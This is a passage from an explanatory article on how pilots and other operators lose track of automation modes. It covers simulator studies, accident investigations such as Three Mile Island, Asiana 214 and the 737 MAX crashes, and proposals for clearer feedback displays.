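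This test relied on what pilots said they would do. In a real aborted takeoff, they might feel the levers pushing forward and hold them back, and some said afterwards that they could. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't understand the autothrottle is unlikely to expect the levers to move. The result is good evidence of gaps in the pilots' knowledge, but it can't show how many of the sixteen would have failed to stop the aircraft.

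The researchers also asked which mode indications would appear during takeoff. The two most important were N1, which means the autothrottle is setting takeoff thrust, and THR HOLD, which means the pilot can now move the levers by hand.

| Indications the pilot predicted | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Both N1 and THR HOLD | 5 |
| N1 only | 9 |
| THR HOLD only | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |

Only one pilot could predict the complete sequence, including the less important indications. A pilot who doesn't expect THR HOLD has no particular reason to look for it at 64 knots, or to worry if it doesn't appear.

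Pilots were also unsure how to get out of a mode. In a hypothetical scenario, air traffic control ordered a change of heading and altitude late in an approach to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to disengage the automatic approach mode, and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button a second time would work, a mistake that would have delayed them in a real emergency.

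Simulator tests of what pilots do have also produced high failure rates. Sarter and Woods later studied the A320, where the throttle lever selects a mode while the autothrottle is engaged and controls thrust directly when it isn't. The autothrottle stays engaged if a crew abandons a landing above 100 feet, but below that height it disengages and the same lever position commands full thrust. Riley reports in Aviation Today that only one of 18 pilots managed the manoeuvre from below 100 feet without flying too fast for the extended wing flaps, and he did it by switching off all the automation and flying by hand. Five others let the aircraft reach its maximum operating speed near the ground.

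In another simulator experiment, reported in 1995, researchers caused uncommanded changes of vertical mode, which the display showed as usual. Rosenkrans reports that 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path. Displaying the correct label did not prevent these deviations, but the result doesn't show whether the pilots missed the label or didn't understand it.

### Where pilots looked

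Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking, which can show whether a pilot looked at a label, in a study published in 2007. Mumaw (2000) outlined the design in a presentation, *What's it doing now?*, just after the team finished collecting the data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with route and altitude changes along the way. Three times during the flight, the researchers put an artificial mode label on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards they tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

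The clearest result concerns the start of the descent. During cruise, the aircraft was in a vertical navigation mode labelled VNAV ALT, which would keep it level. It needed to be in a similar mode, VNAV PTH, to begin descending automatically at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that only four of the twenty pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other sixteen, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it, and seven apparently never looked. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain why.

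Mumaw and Billman use this result to argue that looking is only one link in a chain. A pilot has to look at the label, become aware of what it says, understand what it implies and then act. They suggest ways to test awareness and understanding separately, which makes it possible to distinguish three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the eye tracker shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No look at the label after the change | Check that the pilot didn't learn of the change in another way |
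| Looking without noticing | A look at the label | Hide the display and ask which mode it showed; the pilot can't say |
| Noticing without understanding | A look at the label | The pilot names the mode correctly but can't say what the aircraft will do in it |

The seven pilots who apparently never looked belong in the top row. The nine who looked could belong in either of the other two rows, and the eye-tracking record doesn't show which. Some may have glanced at the letters "VNAV", seen what they expected and read no further. Others may have read the whole label without knowing that VNAV ALT would keep the aircraft level.

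Looking without noticing is also common outside the cockpit. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) in which viewers followed part of the action in a video. Almost half failed to notice an unexpected event in the same place, such as a person walking through in a gorilla suit. Pilots can also miss what an instrument shows while looking at it, because their minds are wandering or they are concentrating on a complicated radio message.

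Sarter and Woods saw something similar in their 737 study. When they simulated the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the related symbols disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing symbols from a display may be a poor way to warn of a fault.

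A pilot who doesn't look at the mode label may still know the mode. People can notice some changes in their peripheral vision. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tracked the eyes of two-pilot crews and found that they relied little on the flight mode annunciator and used various other strategies to follow the autopilot's status. Many airlines ask pilots to call out mode changes so that one pilot can learn of a change from the other. But callouts depend on somebody noticing the change first, and a pilot who keeps track by remembering which buttons he has pressed will miss a transition that nobody commanded.

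Across the 747 study, pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed automatic mode changes.

Pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, according to a Boeing figure, even though a green box appears briefly around the new label. Rosenkrans quotes the figure from a 2004 conference paper by Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw, who attribute it only to "Boeing research". Mumaw had worked on the 747 study, so the figure may have come from there, but the quoted passage doesn't confirm this.

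It also doesn't define "undetected". If the researchers counted every change that pilots didn't look at, they included some that pilots knew about in other ways and left out others that pilots looked at without noticing. The figure doesn't distinguish routine changes that the crew expected from changes that would send the aircraft somewhere unexpected. Pilots probably miss many annunciated changes, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

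### Displays, training or attention?

Researchers have blamed these failures on poor displays, gaps in training and the limits of human attention. Each has some evidence behind it.

Poor displays could account for much of what happened in the simulators. VNAV ALT keeps the aircraft level and VNAV PTH starts its descent, but the labels differ by only three letters. Mumaw was concerned that pilots select modes on one panel and have to confirm them on a separate display. In the 737 study, pilots forgot 11 times to engage a mode after entering a new target. In most of these cases, they had typed the target into a keyboard unit, and the mode button was on another panel. Sarter and Woods suspected that this separation contributed.

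The six pilots finishing their training made nine of these omissions, an average of 1.5 each. The fourteen experienced pilots, using the same controls and displays, made two, or about one for every seven pilots. They had evidently learned from experience to compensate for an awkward layout.

Experience helped much less in unusual situations. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three tasks, and the aborted takeoff wasn't one of them. Pilots rarely abort a takeoff at 40 knots, so a pilot may fly for years without discovering a mistaken belief about what the autothrottle will do. Sarter and Woods also found more problems, and more severe ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had led them to expect. One explanation is that pilots are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. After the simulator flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

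Formal training left some of these gaps. Mumaw complained that pilots moving to computerized cockpits learned how to operate the automation but not why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. Airlines expected them to learn the rest on the job, which was difficult because the cockpit gave too little feedback about the system's state and the automation's behaviour could seem inconsistent.

Display and training problems therefore reinforce each other. If a display doesn't make clear why the aircraft did something surprising, the pilot can't easily correct the belief that led to the surprise.

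Limits on attention would remain even with good displays and thorough training. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which people's performance on a demanding monitoring task declined within 15 minutes. Pilots can't concentrate on every indication for a whole flight, so they have to choose where to look. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, describes a model that predicts these choices from four factors. Salience is how strongly something attracts the eye, and effort is the work of turning to look at it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that there will be something new to see, and value is how useful that information would be. Leaving out the weights that researchers attach to each factor, the model is roughly:

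attention = salience − effort + (expectancy × value)

Suppose, for example, that the mode label has a salience of 2, an effort of 1 and a value of 4. If the pilot expects a change and expectancy is 4, the total is 2 − 1 + (4 × 4), or 17. If the pilot expects no change and expectancy is 0, the total falls to 1, even though the information is just as valuable. Only salience can then draw the pilot's eye, so a pilot who hasn't foreseen an uncommanded transition is likely to miss a faint or brief signal of it.

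In the model, expectancy depends on what the pilot knows, so knowledge and attention are hard to separate. An apparent attention failure may have begun as a gap in the pilot's knowledge of the system.

Airlines rely partly on the second pilot to catch what the first one misses. Jarvis tested how two pilots divide their attention by recording the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. The crews flew with and without the autopilot, and the pilots took turns flying and monitoring. The table shows how many seconds each pilot spent, on average, looking at two displays during a period of 375 seconds:

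| Pilot and display | Flying by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude display | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude display | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36.4 | 50.5 |

When the autopilot was on, both pilots looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot divided attention between the two displays in much the same way as the flying pilot, and didn't make up for the flying pilot's shift.

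If two pilots each missed 35 percent of mode changes independently, both would miss the same change about 12 percent of the time (0.35 × 0.35). If they always missed the same changes, the figure would be 35 percent. Jarvis's table doesn't show where real crews fall between these extremes, because it covers other displays and gives total viewing times, not when each pilot looked. But it does give a reason to doubt that a second pilot is a fully independent check.

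Jarvis also criticizes accident reports that blame "inadequate monitoring". Investigators usually infer this because the crew missed something, without any record of where the pilots were looking. They also assume that the crew could have monitored adequately, which researchers have not established.

The descent problem in the 747 study helps show how much each explanation can account for. A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked, and any of the nine others who looked without noticing. It would have done little for a pilot who read "VNAV ALT" correctly but thought the aircraft would descend. That pilot needed better training or a display that showed what the aircraft was going to do. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that both poor observability and gaps in pilots' understanding contributed to the problems in their study.

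Differences in what the display shows and in what the pilot has learned to expect can explain why pilots catch some mode changes and miss others. Limited attention is the least satisfactory explanation on its own, because people's attention is limited both when they catch a change and when they miss one.

Much of this evidence comes from small groups of pilots and older aircraft. Torron, Jamal and colleagues (2021) gathered more observations from each person by giving 19 pilots 15 monitoring challenges in a Boeing 737-700 simulator. In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Sarter (2024) found that data on how pilots divide their attention between displays were still limited. Existing guidance tended to describe what pilots should achieve and say little about how to achieve it.

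## What happened when feedback was missing or misleading?

Most of the pilots who lost track of a mode in the experiments above were in simulators. Operators have made similar mistakes in real aircraft, on ships and in a nuclear power plant, and official investigators have examined the worst cases at length. Each of the six accidents below involved a different failure of feedback.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the command

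In the early hours of 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. When the pressure fell, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The metal casing failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods.

At Three Mile Island, a lamp in the control room led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The lamp was right whenever the valve closed when signaled, so it misled operators only when the valve stuck, which was when they most needed to know the valve's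 position.

The operators had other evidence, but it was confusing. The pressure kept falling, which suggested a leak. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, was rising, which suggested too much water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill up, so they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The system was actually short of water, and steam forming elsewhere was helping to push up the level in the tank.

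The control room had no direct indication that the water was boiling. Operators had to work that out from the pressure and temperature readings. At about 2,150 pounds per square inch, roughly the plant's normal pressure, water boils at about 645°F, so water at 580°F stays liquid. At 1,300 pounds per square inch, the boiling point is slightly below 580°F, so water at that same temperature turns to steam.

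The operators had to work out what was happening while more than 100 alarms went off, and they had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

Other investigators had blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but thought operator error did not explain why they acted as they did. It also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on warnings. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had noticed that operators mistakenly turned off emergency cooling during a similar incident at another plant. He asked for clear new instructions 13 months before the accident, but none followed.

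A lamp wired to the valve's actual position would probably have helped a lot, since the operators had two hours to act on it and could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same pipe. The commission recommended considering such indicators. But a correct lamp would not have solved everything, because the emergency procedure did not state that the leak would continue until somebody closed the second valve.

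### Strasbourg: one window for two kinds of descent

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a late change of plan. The crew had meant to approach from one end of the runway and then circle round to land from the other. The controller cleared them for a direct approach instead, but they were too high and too fast to fly it. When he warned them that their original plan would mean a delay, they decided to fly the full procedure for the approach he had cleared them for. He shortened it by guiding them by radar towards the start of the final descent.

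The aircraft began its descent in about the right place but much too fast. According to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an analysis by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University, it descended at 3,300 feet per minute, when about 800 would have been normal. At that rate, it took only about 43 seconds to descend from 5,000 feet to 2,620 feet, where it hit a mountain. It should have been at about 4,300 feet at that point. Eighty-seven of the 96 people aboard died.

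On the A320, descent angles and vertical speeds shared one small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 820 feet per minute, which is close to the normal rate for this approach, so the accident could have resulted from entering the digits for the correct angle while in vertical speed mode.

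The investigators could not determine with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast, although the numbers match closely and people often describe the confusion as an established fact. They thought it fairly probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value, and very unlikely, though possible, that the control unit had failed. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, that the design of the controls for the vertical modes "could have contributed".

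The crew did not notice the descent, whatever started it. The instruments correctly showed a vertical speed about four times too high, but the investigators thought the display gave too little warning to a crew who already misunderstood the situation. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, only 162 of them on the A320, but he could recognize an abnormal descent. Less than seven weeks earlier, another A320 he was flying had begun descending at 5,000 feet per minute as it approached its selected altitude, and he had overridden the autopilot. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer could explain that incident.

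On the night of the Air Inter accident, one of the pilots was busy lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft to land. The investigators criticized the two pilots for communicating little and failing to cross-check each other. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. The French authorities did not require one, and Flight International reported that Air Inter had chosen not to fit it because it produced many false alarms.

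### Royal Majesty: a position that nobody was measuring

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna separated and the receiver lost the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the ship was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million.

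Dead reckoning goes wrong when wind or current moves the ship in a way that the speed and heading readings do not capture. If x is the starting position, v the measured velocity, c the unmeasured drift and t the time, then:

calculated position = x + vt

true position = x + (v + c)t

The position error equals the drift speed multiplied by the time since the last independent fix, so it grows until someone takes another. An error of 17 miles after about 34 hours means the ship drifted at an average of half a knot, too slowly for anyone on the bridge to feel.

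The officers believed they were looking at satellite positions, but the receiver had switched to dead reckoning. It had sounded a short alarm when it changed mode and still displayed "DR" in small type, but nobody responded. The autopilot did not respond either. The NTSB (1997) explained in a safety letter that the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the receiver's change of mode or the data marking the position as invalid. The autopilot stopped correcting for wind, current and sea, while its display still showed the ship on the planned track.

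The bridge had an alarm for position errors, but it compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two calculations drifted away from the ship's true position together, so the alarm did not sound. Agreement between two displays is good evidence that they are right only if they use different sources of information.

The ship also had a radio navigation system called Loran-C, but the officers did not properly check the GPS against it. They also missed cues outside the ship. One officer reported passing a buoy that he had not seen, and lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the planned route. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in the probable cause and also blamed the company's failure to prepare them to use it. The investigators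 also faulted the design of the bridge system. A conspicuous, continuous warning would have had a day and a half to attract somebody's attention, which makes this one of the stronger cases for better feedback.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying, an experienced captain, was still training on the 777 with an instructor beside him. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) reconstructs what happened when he tried to descend faster.

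The pilot selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set a higher altitude for a possible abandoned landing, so the aircraft started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. He then lowered the nose and descended by hand, believing that the autothrottle would still control the speed.

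The flight mode annunciator displayed HOLD, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The label is also easy to misread. A pilot might think the autothrottle is holding the speed, when it is only leaving the levers where they are. On the 777, an autothrottle that is armed but not engaged can start by itself if the speed gets too low. The pilot was counting on this protection, but it did not work in HOLD mode.

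At first, idle thrust helped the aircraft descend to the correct path. It then needed more thrust to stay on that path, but the thrust remained at idle. Its speed fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137. The crew could have seen this on the airspeed display, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that the thrust levers at idle and the high rate of descent were also warning signs. When the crew decided to climb away, it was too late for the aircraft to do so, and it struck a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died, and 99 percent of the people aboard survived.

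The NTSB (2014) determined that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's pilot training, fatigue, and the pilot's limited practice at visual approaches. The NTSB asked for better training on autothrottle modes and the logic that activates the autothrottle automatically. Such training might have taught the pilot what HOLD meant, but he would still have had to notice that the autothrottle was in that mode.

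In the 737 simulator study, the autothrottle pushed the thrust levers forward, which many pilots had not expected. The Asiana captain expected the autothrottle to move the levers forward, but it left them at idle.

### USS John S. McCain: steering from the wrong station

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was entering the busy Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) traces the accident to a routine attempt to divide work. The helmsman was having trouble managing both steering and speed, so the captain ordered a second sailor at the next station to take over the speed. During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering to that station too.

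The helmsman turned his wheel, got no response and announced that he had lost steering. The steering was working, but it was controlled from the station beside him, where the rudder was set to the centre. The ship had needed a little right rudder to stay on course, so with the rudder centred it began to turn left.

The crew then tried to slow down, but the second sailor controlled only the left of the two propeller shafts at that point. He slowed it while the right one kept driving, which tightened the turn to the left. Control of the steering moved between stations several more times as people tried to recover it. The ship turned across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*, and they collided at 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

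When the wheel did nothing, the helmsman could not tell whether the rudder had jammed, a connection had broken, or another station had control of a working rudder. The touchscreens had information about which station had control, but the crew did not work it out in time. The steering system was also in a backup mode that let one station take control without any action by the station giving it up. Normal operation required that action, which might have alerted the helmsman.

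The NTSB found that the probable cause was the US Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. Some of the sailors on watch came from another ship with different steering equipment. The investigators listed the crew's confusion and the backup mode as contributing factors, and also examined the design of the bridge system. According to Professional Mariner, they found that fatigue had likely affected many of the key people on the bridge, and the two crews never spoke by radio. A clearer indication of who was steering could have removed one source of confusion, but the crew would still have had to deal with the uneven thrust.

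### Boeing 737 MAX: a function that pilots had not heard of

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Bishoftu on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a function called MCAS, which automatically tilted part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. An aircraft can stall if this angle gets too large.

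The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the trim switches on his control wheel to bring it back up, and after a pause MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

The pilots could see and feel some of what MCAS was doing, because the trim wheels beside their seats turned and the control column grew heavy. They also had a stall warning and airspeed readings that disagreed. No display identified MCAS, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its findings on the crash in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), and a KNKT summary describes MCAS as an "undisclosed" system that took data only from the faulty sensor. A crew who had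 never heard of MCAS had little chance of connecting the stall warning with the movement of the trim wheels.

An alert labelled "AOA DISAGREE" should have warned the pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have it, but the software activated the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, according to a company statement reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*. Most of the aircraft did not have that indicator, including the one that crashed near Jakarta. Boeing's engineers had discovered the discrepancy in 2017, but the company did not publicly acknowledge it until April 2019, in a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was 'not activated as intended'* (2019).

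On its *737 MAX Updates* (2019) page, Boeing argued that pilots did not need the missing alert because their recommended actions depended on other instruments. Boeing had an obvious interest in saying so, but the alert would not have mentioned MCAS or told the crew to switch off the electric trim. It might have been more useful to mechanics. The investigators noted that earlier crews had no alert to report, and that such a report would have helped mechanics identify the bad sensor.

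Another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they stopped it by switching off the electric trim and landed safely. They did not report everything that happened, and the mechanics did not fix the problem. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) summarizes the official finding that a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance caused the crash.

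The Ethiopian crash is harder to blame on secrecy. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes it to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, and also criticizes the lack of documentation for crews. The NTSB called that criticism misleading because Boeing had described MCAS to all MAX operators four months before the crash. The NTSB also concluded that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left out its evidence.

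The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The BEA, the French investigation bureau, includes inappropriate crew actions in its short description of the accident. This crew seem to have understood at least part of what was happening but lacked what Christoffersen and Woods call directability, the ability to redirect the machine. Better feedback alone might not have saved them.

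### How the failures differ

| Accident | What the operators believed | What the system was doing | What the displays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The relief valve had closed | The valve was stuck open and losing water | The signal to close the valve, but not its position |
| Strasbourg | The descent was normal | Descending about four times too fast | A selected value that was easy to misread, and the true vertical speed |
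| *Royal Majesty* | GPS was tracking the ship | Calculating a position without allowing for drift | A precise but false position, with a small "DR" label |
| Asiana 214 | The autothrottle would maintain the speed | Leaving the thrust at idle | "HOLD", and a falling airspeed |
| *John S. McCain* | The steering had failed | Steering from another station | The station in control, on touchscreens the crew misunderstood |
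| 737 MAX (Lion Air) | Not clear, but they had never heard of MCAS | Pushing the nose down because of a false reading | The effects of MCAS, but neither its name nor the sensor alert |

At Three Mile Island, the designers needed to connect the lamp to something that measured the valve's position. A bigger or brighter lamp would only have reinforced the operators' mistake. On *Royal Majesty*, the receiver already had the crucial information, and a larger label and a longer alarm could have conveyed it. The Asiana crew needed to notice the word HOLD and know what it implied. On the first MAX flight, the crew lacked both an alert and the background knowledge to interpret what they saw. A light labelled "MCAS" would have meant nothing to them because they had never come across the term.

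### What accidents can prove

These investigations are good evidence that poor feedback can contribute to a disaster, because investigators can compare recordings of what the equipment did with what the operators said and did, and sometimes with what survivors remember. At Three Mile Island, they could establish how the lamp worked, what the operators concluded from it and how long the leak continued as a result. The evidence from Strasbourg is less direct because nobody can be sure which mode the pilots thought they had selected.

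Accident counts are a poor measure of how often a display misleads people. Suppose a hypothetical fleet makes 500,000 approaches a year, and its pilots select the wrong descent mode once in every 10,000 approaches. They will make 50 wrong selections a year. If they catch 99 out of 100, and every uncaught mistake ends in a crash, the fleet will have one crash every two years. Another design might confuse pilots ten times as often but make the mistake so obvious that they miss only one in 1,000. The fleet would then have 500 wrong selections a year and the same number of crashes. Accident reports alone therefore can't show which part of a design needs fixing, and someone also has to count the mistakes that crews caught.

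Incidents that ended well supply a little of this missing information. In 1977, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators also interfered with the emergency cooling, but they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9 percent power. The crew who landed the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash faced the same fault with the same displays. Both incidents show that poor feedback did not make disaster certain, and they suggest that the problem was not limited to one crew.

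These six cases were chosen because feedback failed in them, so they can't show what share of accidents feedback failures cause. Asiana 214 and *John S. McCain* could also serve as examples of fatigue, and nearly all six could serve as examples of poor training. The investigators usually named several causes and did not try to calculate how much each contributed.

The French investigators' recommendations also need to be read with care. The investigators wanted to favour safety where there was doubt, so some of their recommendations concerned points that they could not prove or that had no direct connection with the accident. They also warned that their understanding came from a long investigation and might differ substantially from the situation at the time. The descent lasted only 43 seconds, and it is easy to see which number the pilots should have looked at after studying it for months.

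We can only guess whether a better display would have prevented an accident, but some guesses are safer than others. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to close a second valve, and the officers of *Royal Majesty* had a day and a half to compare two navigation systems. Either group would probably have acted on a clear warning. The Strasbourg crew had less than a minute, were busy with something else and were already overlooking a correct reading of their vertical speed. If the crew did make the wrong selection, an unambiguous mode display might have prevented it. Once the descent had begun, they would have needed a warning much harder to ignore than another number.

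## How should automation show what it is doing?

The Strasbourg crew needed a warning that was harder to ignore, while the operators at Three Mile Island needed a lamp wired to a different part of the valve. A designer therefore has to decide what a system should measure before deciding how to display it.

### Measure the result as well as the request

A lamp wired to a position switch would show whether the valve had closed. Showing the command as well is better, because the operator can see when the computer has sent the command to close but the valve is still open. Valves take time to move, so the display should mark this disagreement as a fault only after the normal closing time has passed. Otherwise it would flag every routine closure, and operators would learn to ignore the warning.

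When the receiver on *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal, it showed only a small "DR", for dead reckoning. A better display would change the position symbol, perhaps to a circle that grows with the time since the last satellite fix. If the designer assumed that the ship might drift at up to one knot, the circle's radius would grow by one nautical mile an hour, reaching 34 nautical miles after 34 hours, and officers would be unlikely to mistake it for a precise position. The receiver should also send the warning in a form that the autopilot and other connected systems can use.

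A display of control effort should show how much control the automation has left. At 10:13:10 the China Airlines 747's control wheel stood at about 20 degrees, which means little to a pilot who doesn't know that the autopilot's limit was 22.9 degrees. A bar filled to 87 percent would have been clearer. A forecast of when the wheel would reach the limit would also have helped. The wheel had moved about 13 degrees in 40 seconds, and at that rate it would have reached the limit in about nine more seconds. The forecast would have been wrong, because the movement slowed and the wheel took around half a minute, but it would have come 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

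### Show what the mode will do

Many mode labels name a method but not its result, so the pilot has to work out the result. Sarter and Woods suggest displaying the active target with the mode. On the MD-80, adjusting the rate of climb removed the altitude target, and a display reading "1,000 feet per minute, no level-off" would have shown this at once. For the same reason, an armed mode should be displayed with the condition that will engage it. Hutchins, in *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, a report for NASA, found that cockpits mostly did not show the conditions for arming or engaging a mode, so pilots had to remember them.

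Hutchins thought text was part of the problem, because pilots have to work out what a label means but can quickly see a difference in shape or position. He wanted conditions with different consequences to look different. His interface replaced the panel of mode buttons with icons that pilots touched to select a mode. Both pilots could use the same picture to check the state, change it and discuss it. A working prototype ran in a NASA simulator.

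A drawing of the flight path can also show the aircraft's next move. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, designed a display of the vertical flight path in response to mode-awareness problems. In the 747 study, most pilots did not correct VNAV ALT in time to start their descent. On a side view, VNAV ALT would appear as a level line running past the planned descent point, and VNAV PTH as a line sloping downwards. A pilot could see the difference without remembering what the abbreviations meant.

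Such a prediction holds only while the mode stays the same. Sarter and Woods see the same problem in their idea for a history display, which would trace past instructions and behaviour and project them forward. They note that the projection would need some intelligence, because the automation's future behaviour depends on events that have not happened yet. A designer could end the line at the next foreseeable change and mark what would cause it.

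A log of past mode changes is easier to provide, and it shows how the crew got into the current mode. An entry such as "vertical speed, selected by first officer, 14:02" would also help two pilots keep track of each other's settings. But reading takes time, so the log will be most useful when a crew is puzzled and not yet in a hurry.

### Make the change noticeable

When automation changes mode without a command from the pilot, it needs a signal that works even if the pilot isn't expecting one. Pilots are often looking at something else, so Sarter and Woods propose using sound or touch. They cite Andrew Monk, who in 1986 reduced mode errors by a third by having each keystroke play a sound that depended on the mode. But they caution that researchers had barely begun to study such signals and could give designers little tested advice.

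In *Good vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested vibration as a way to signal mode changes to pilots. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a simulator in three groups. One group had only visual signals, another had only a vibrating device on the wrist, and the third had both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that the group with only visual signals noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the device usually responded about a second sooner, and in one case took two seconds instead of five.

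The vibrations did not interfere with the pilots' visual tasks. They also indicated the type of change, with one kind signalled on the inner wrist and another on the outer wrist. Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that pilots misidentified only seven of 168 changes. However, they sometimes missed a vibration when that arm was busy, and the shaking of a real aircraft might mask the signal. The pilots also knew that detecting these changes was part of their task, whereas a crew six hours into a flight may not be expecting them.

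Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested two signals designed for peripheral vision, a more conspicuous mode label and a strip of light along the bottom of the screens. Pilots noticed more mode changes than with the ordinary label but still missed many when they were busy. A later experiment found that such signals are much less noticeable against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have. This may be one reason pilots missed changes.

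Touch has helped in some settings but not in others. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* found that adding sound to a visual warning helped people take over a train sooner, but adding touch did not. In *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load*, drone operators took an average of 3.23 seconds to detect a change in the wind from figures on a panel, 2.61 seconds with extra visual cues, and 1.67 seconds when vibration was added to those cues. A designer would have to test vibration in the specific job where it will be used.

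A signal can also indicate what the operator has to do. The experimental car in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* played two descending notes when the driver had to resume steering, and three when the driver had to control both steering and speed.

### Put the mode where pilots already look

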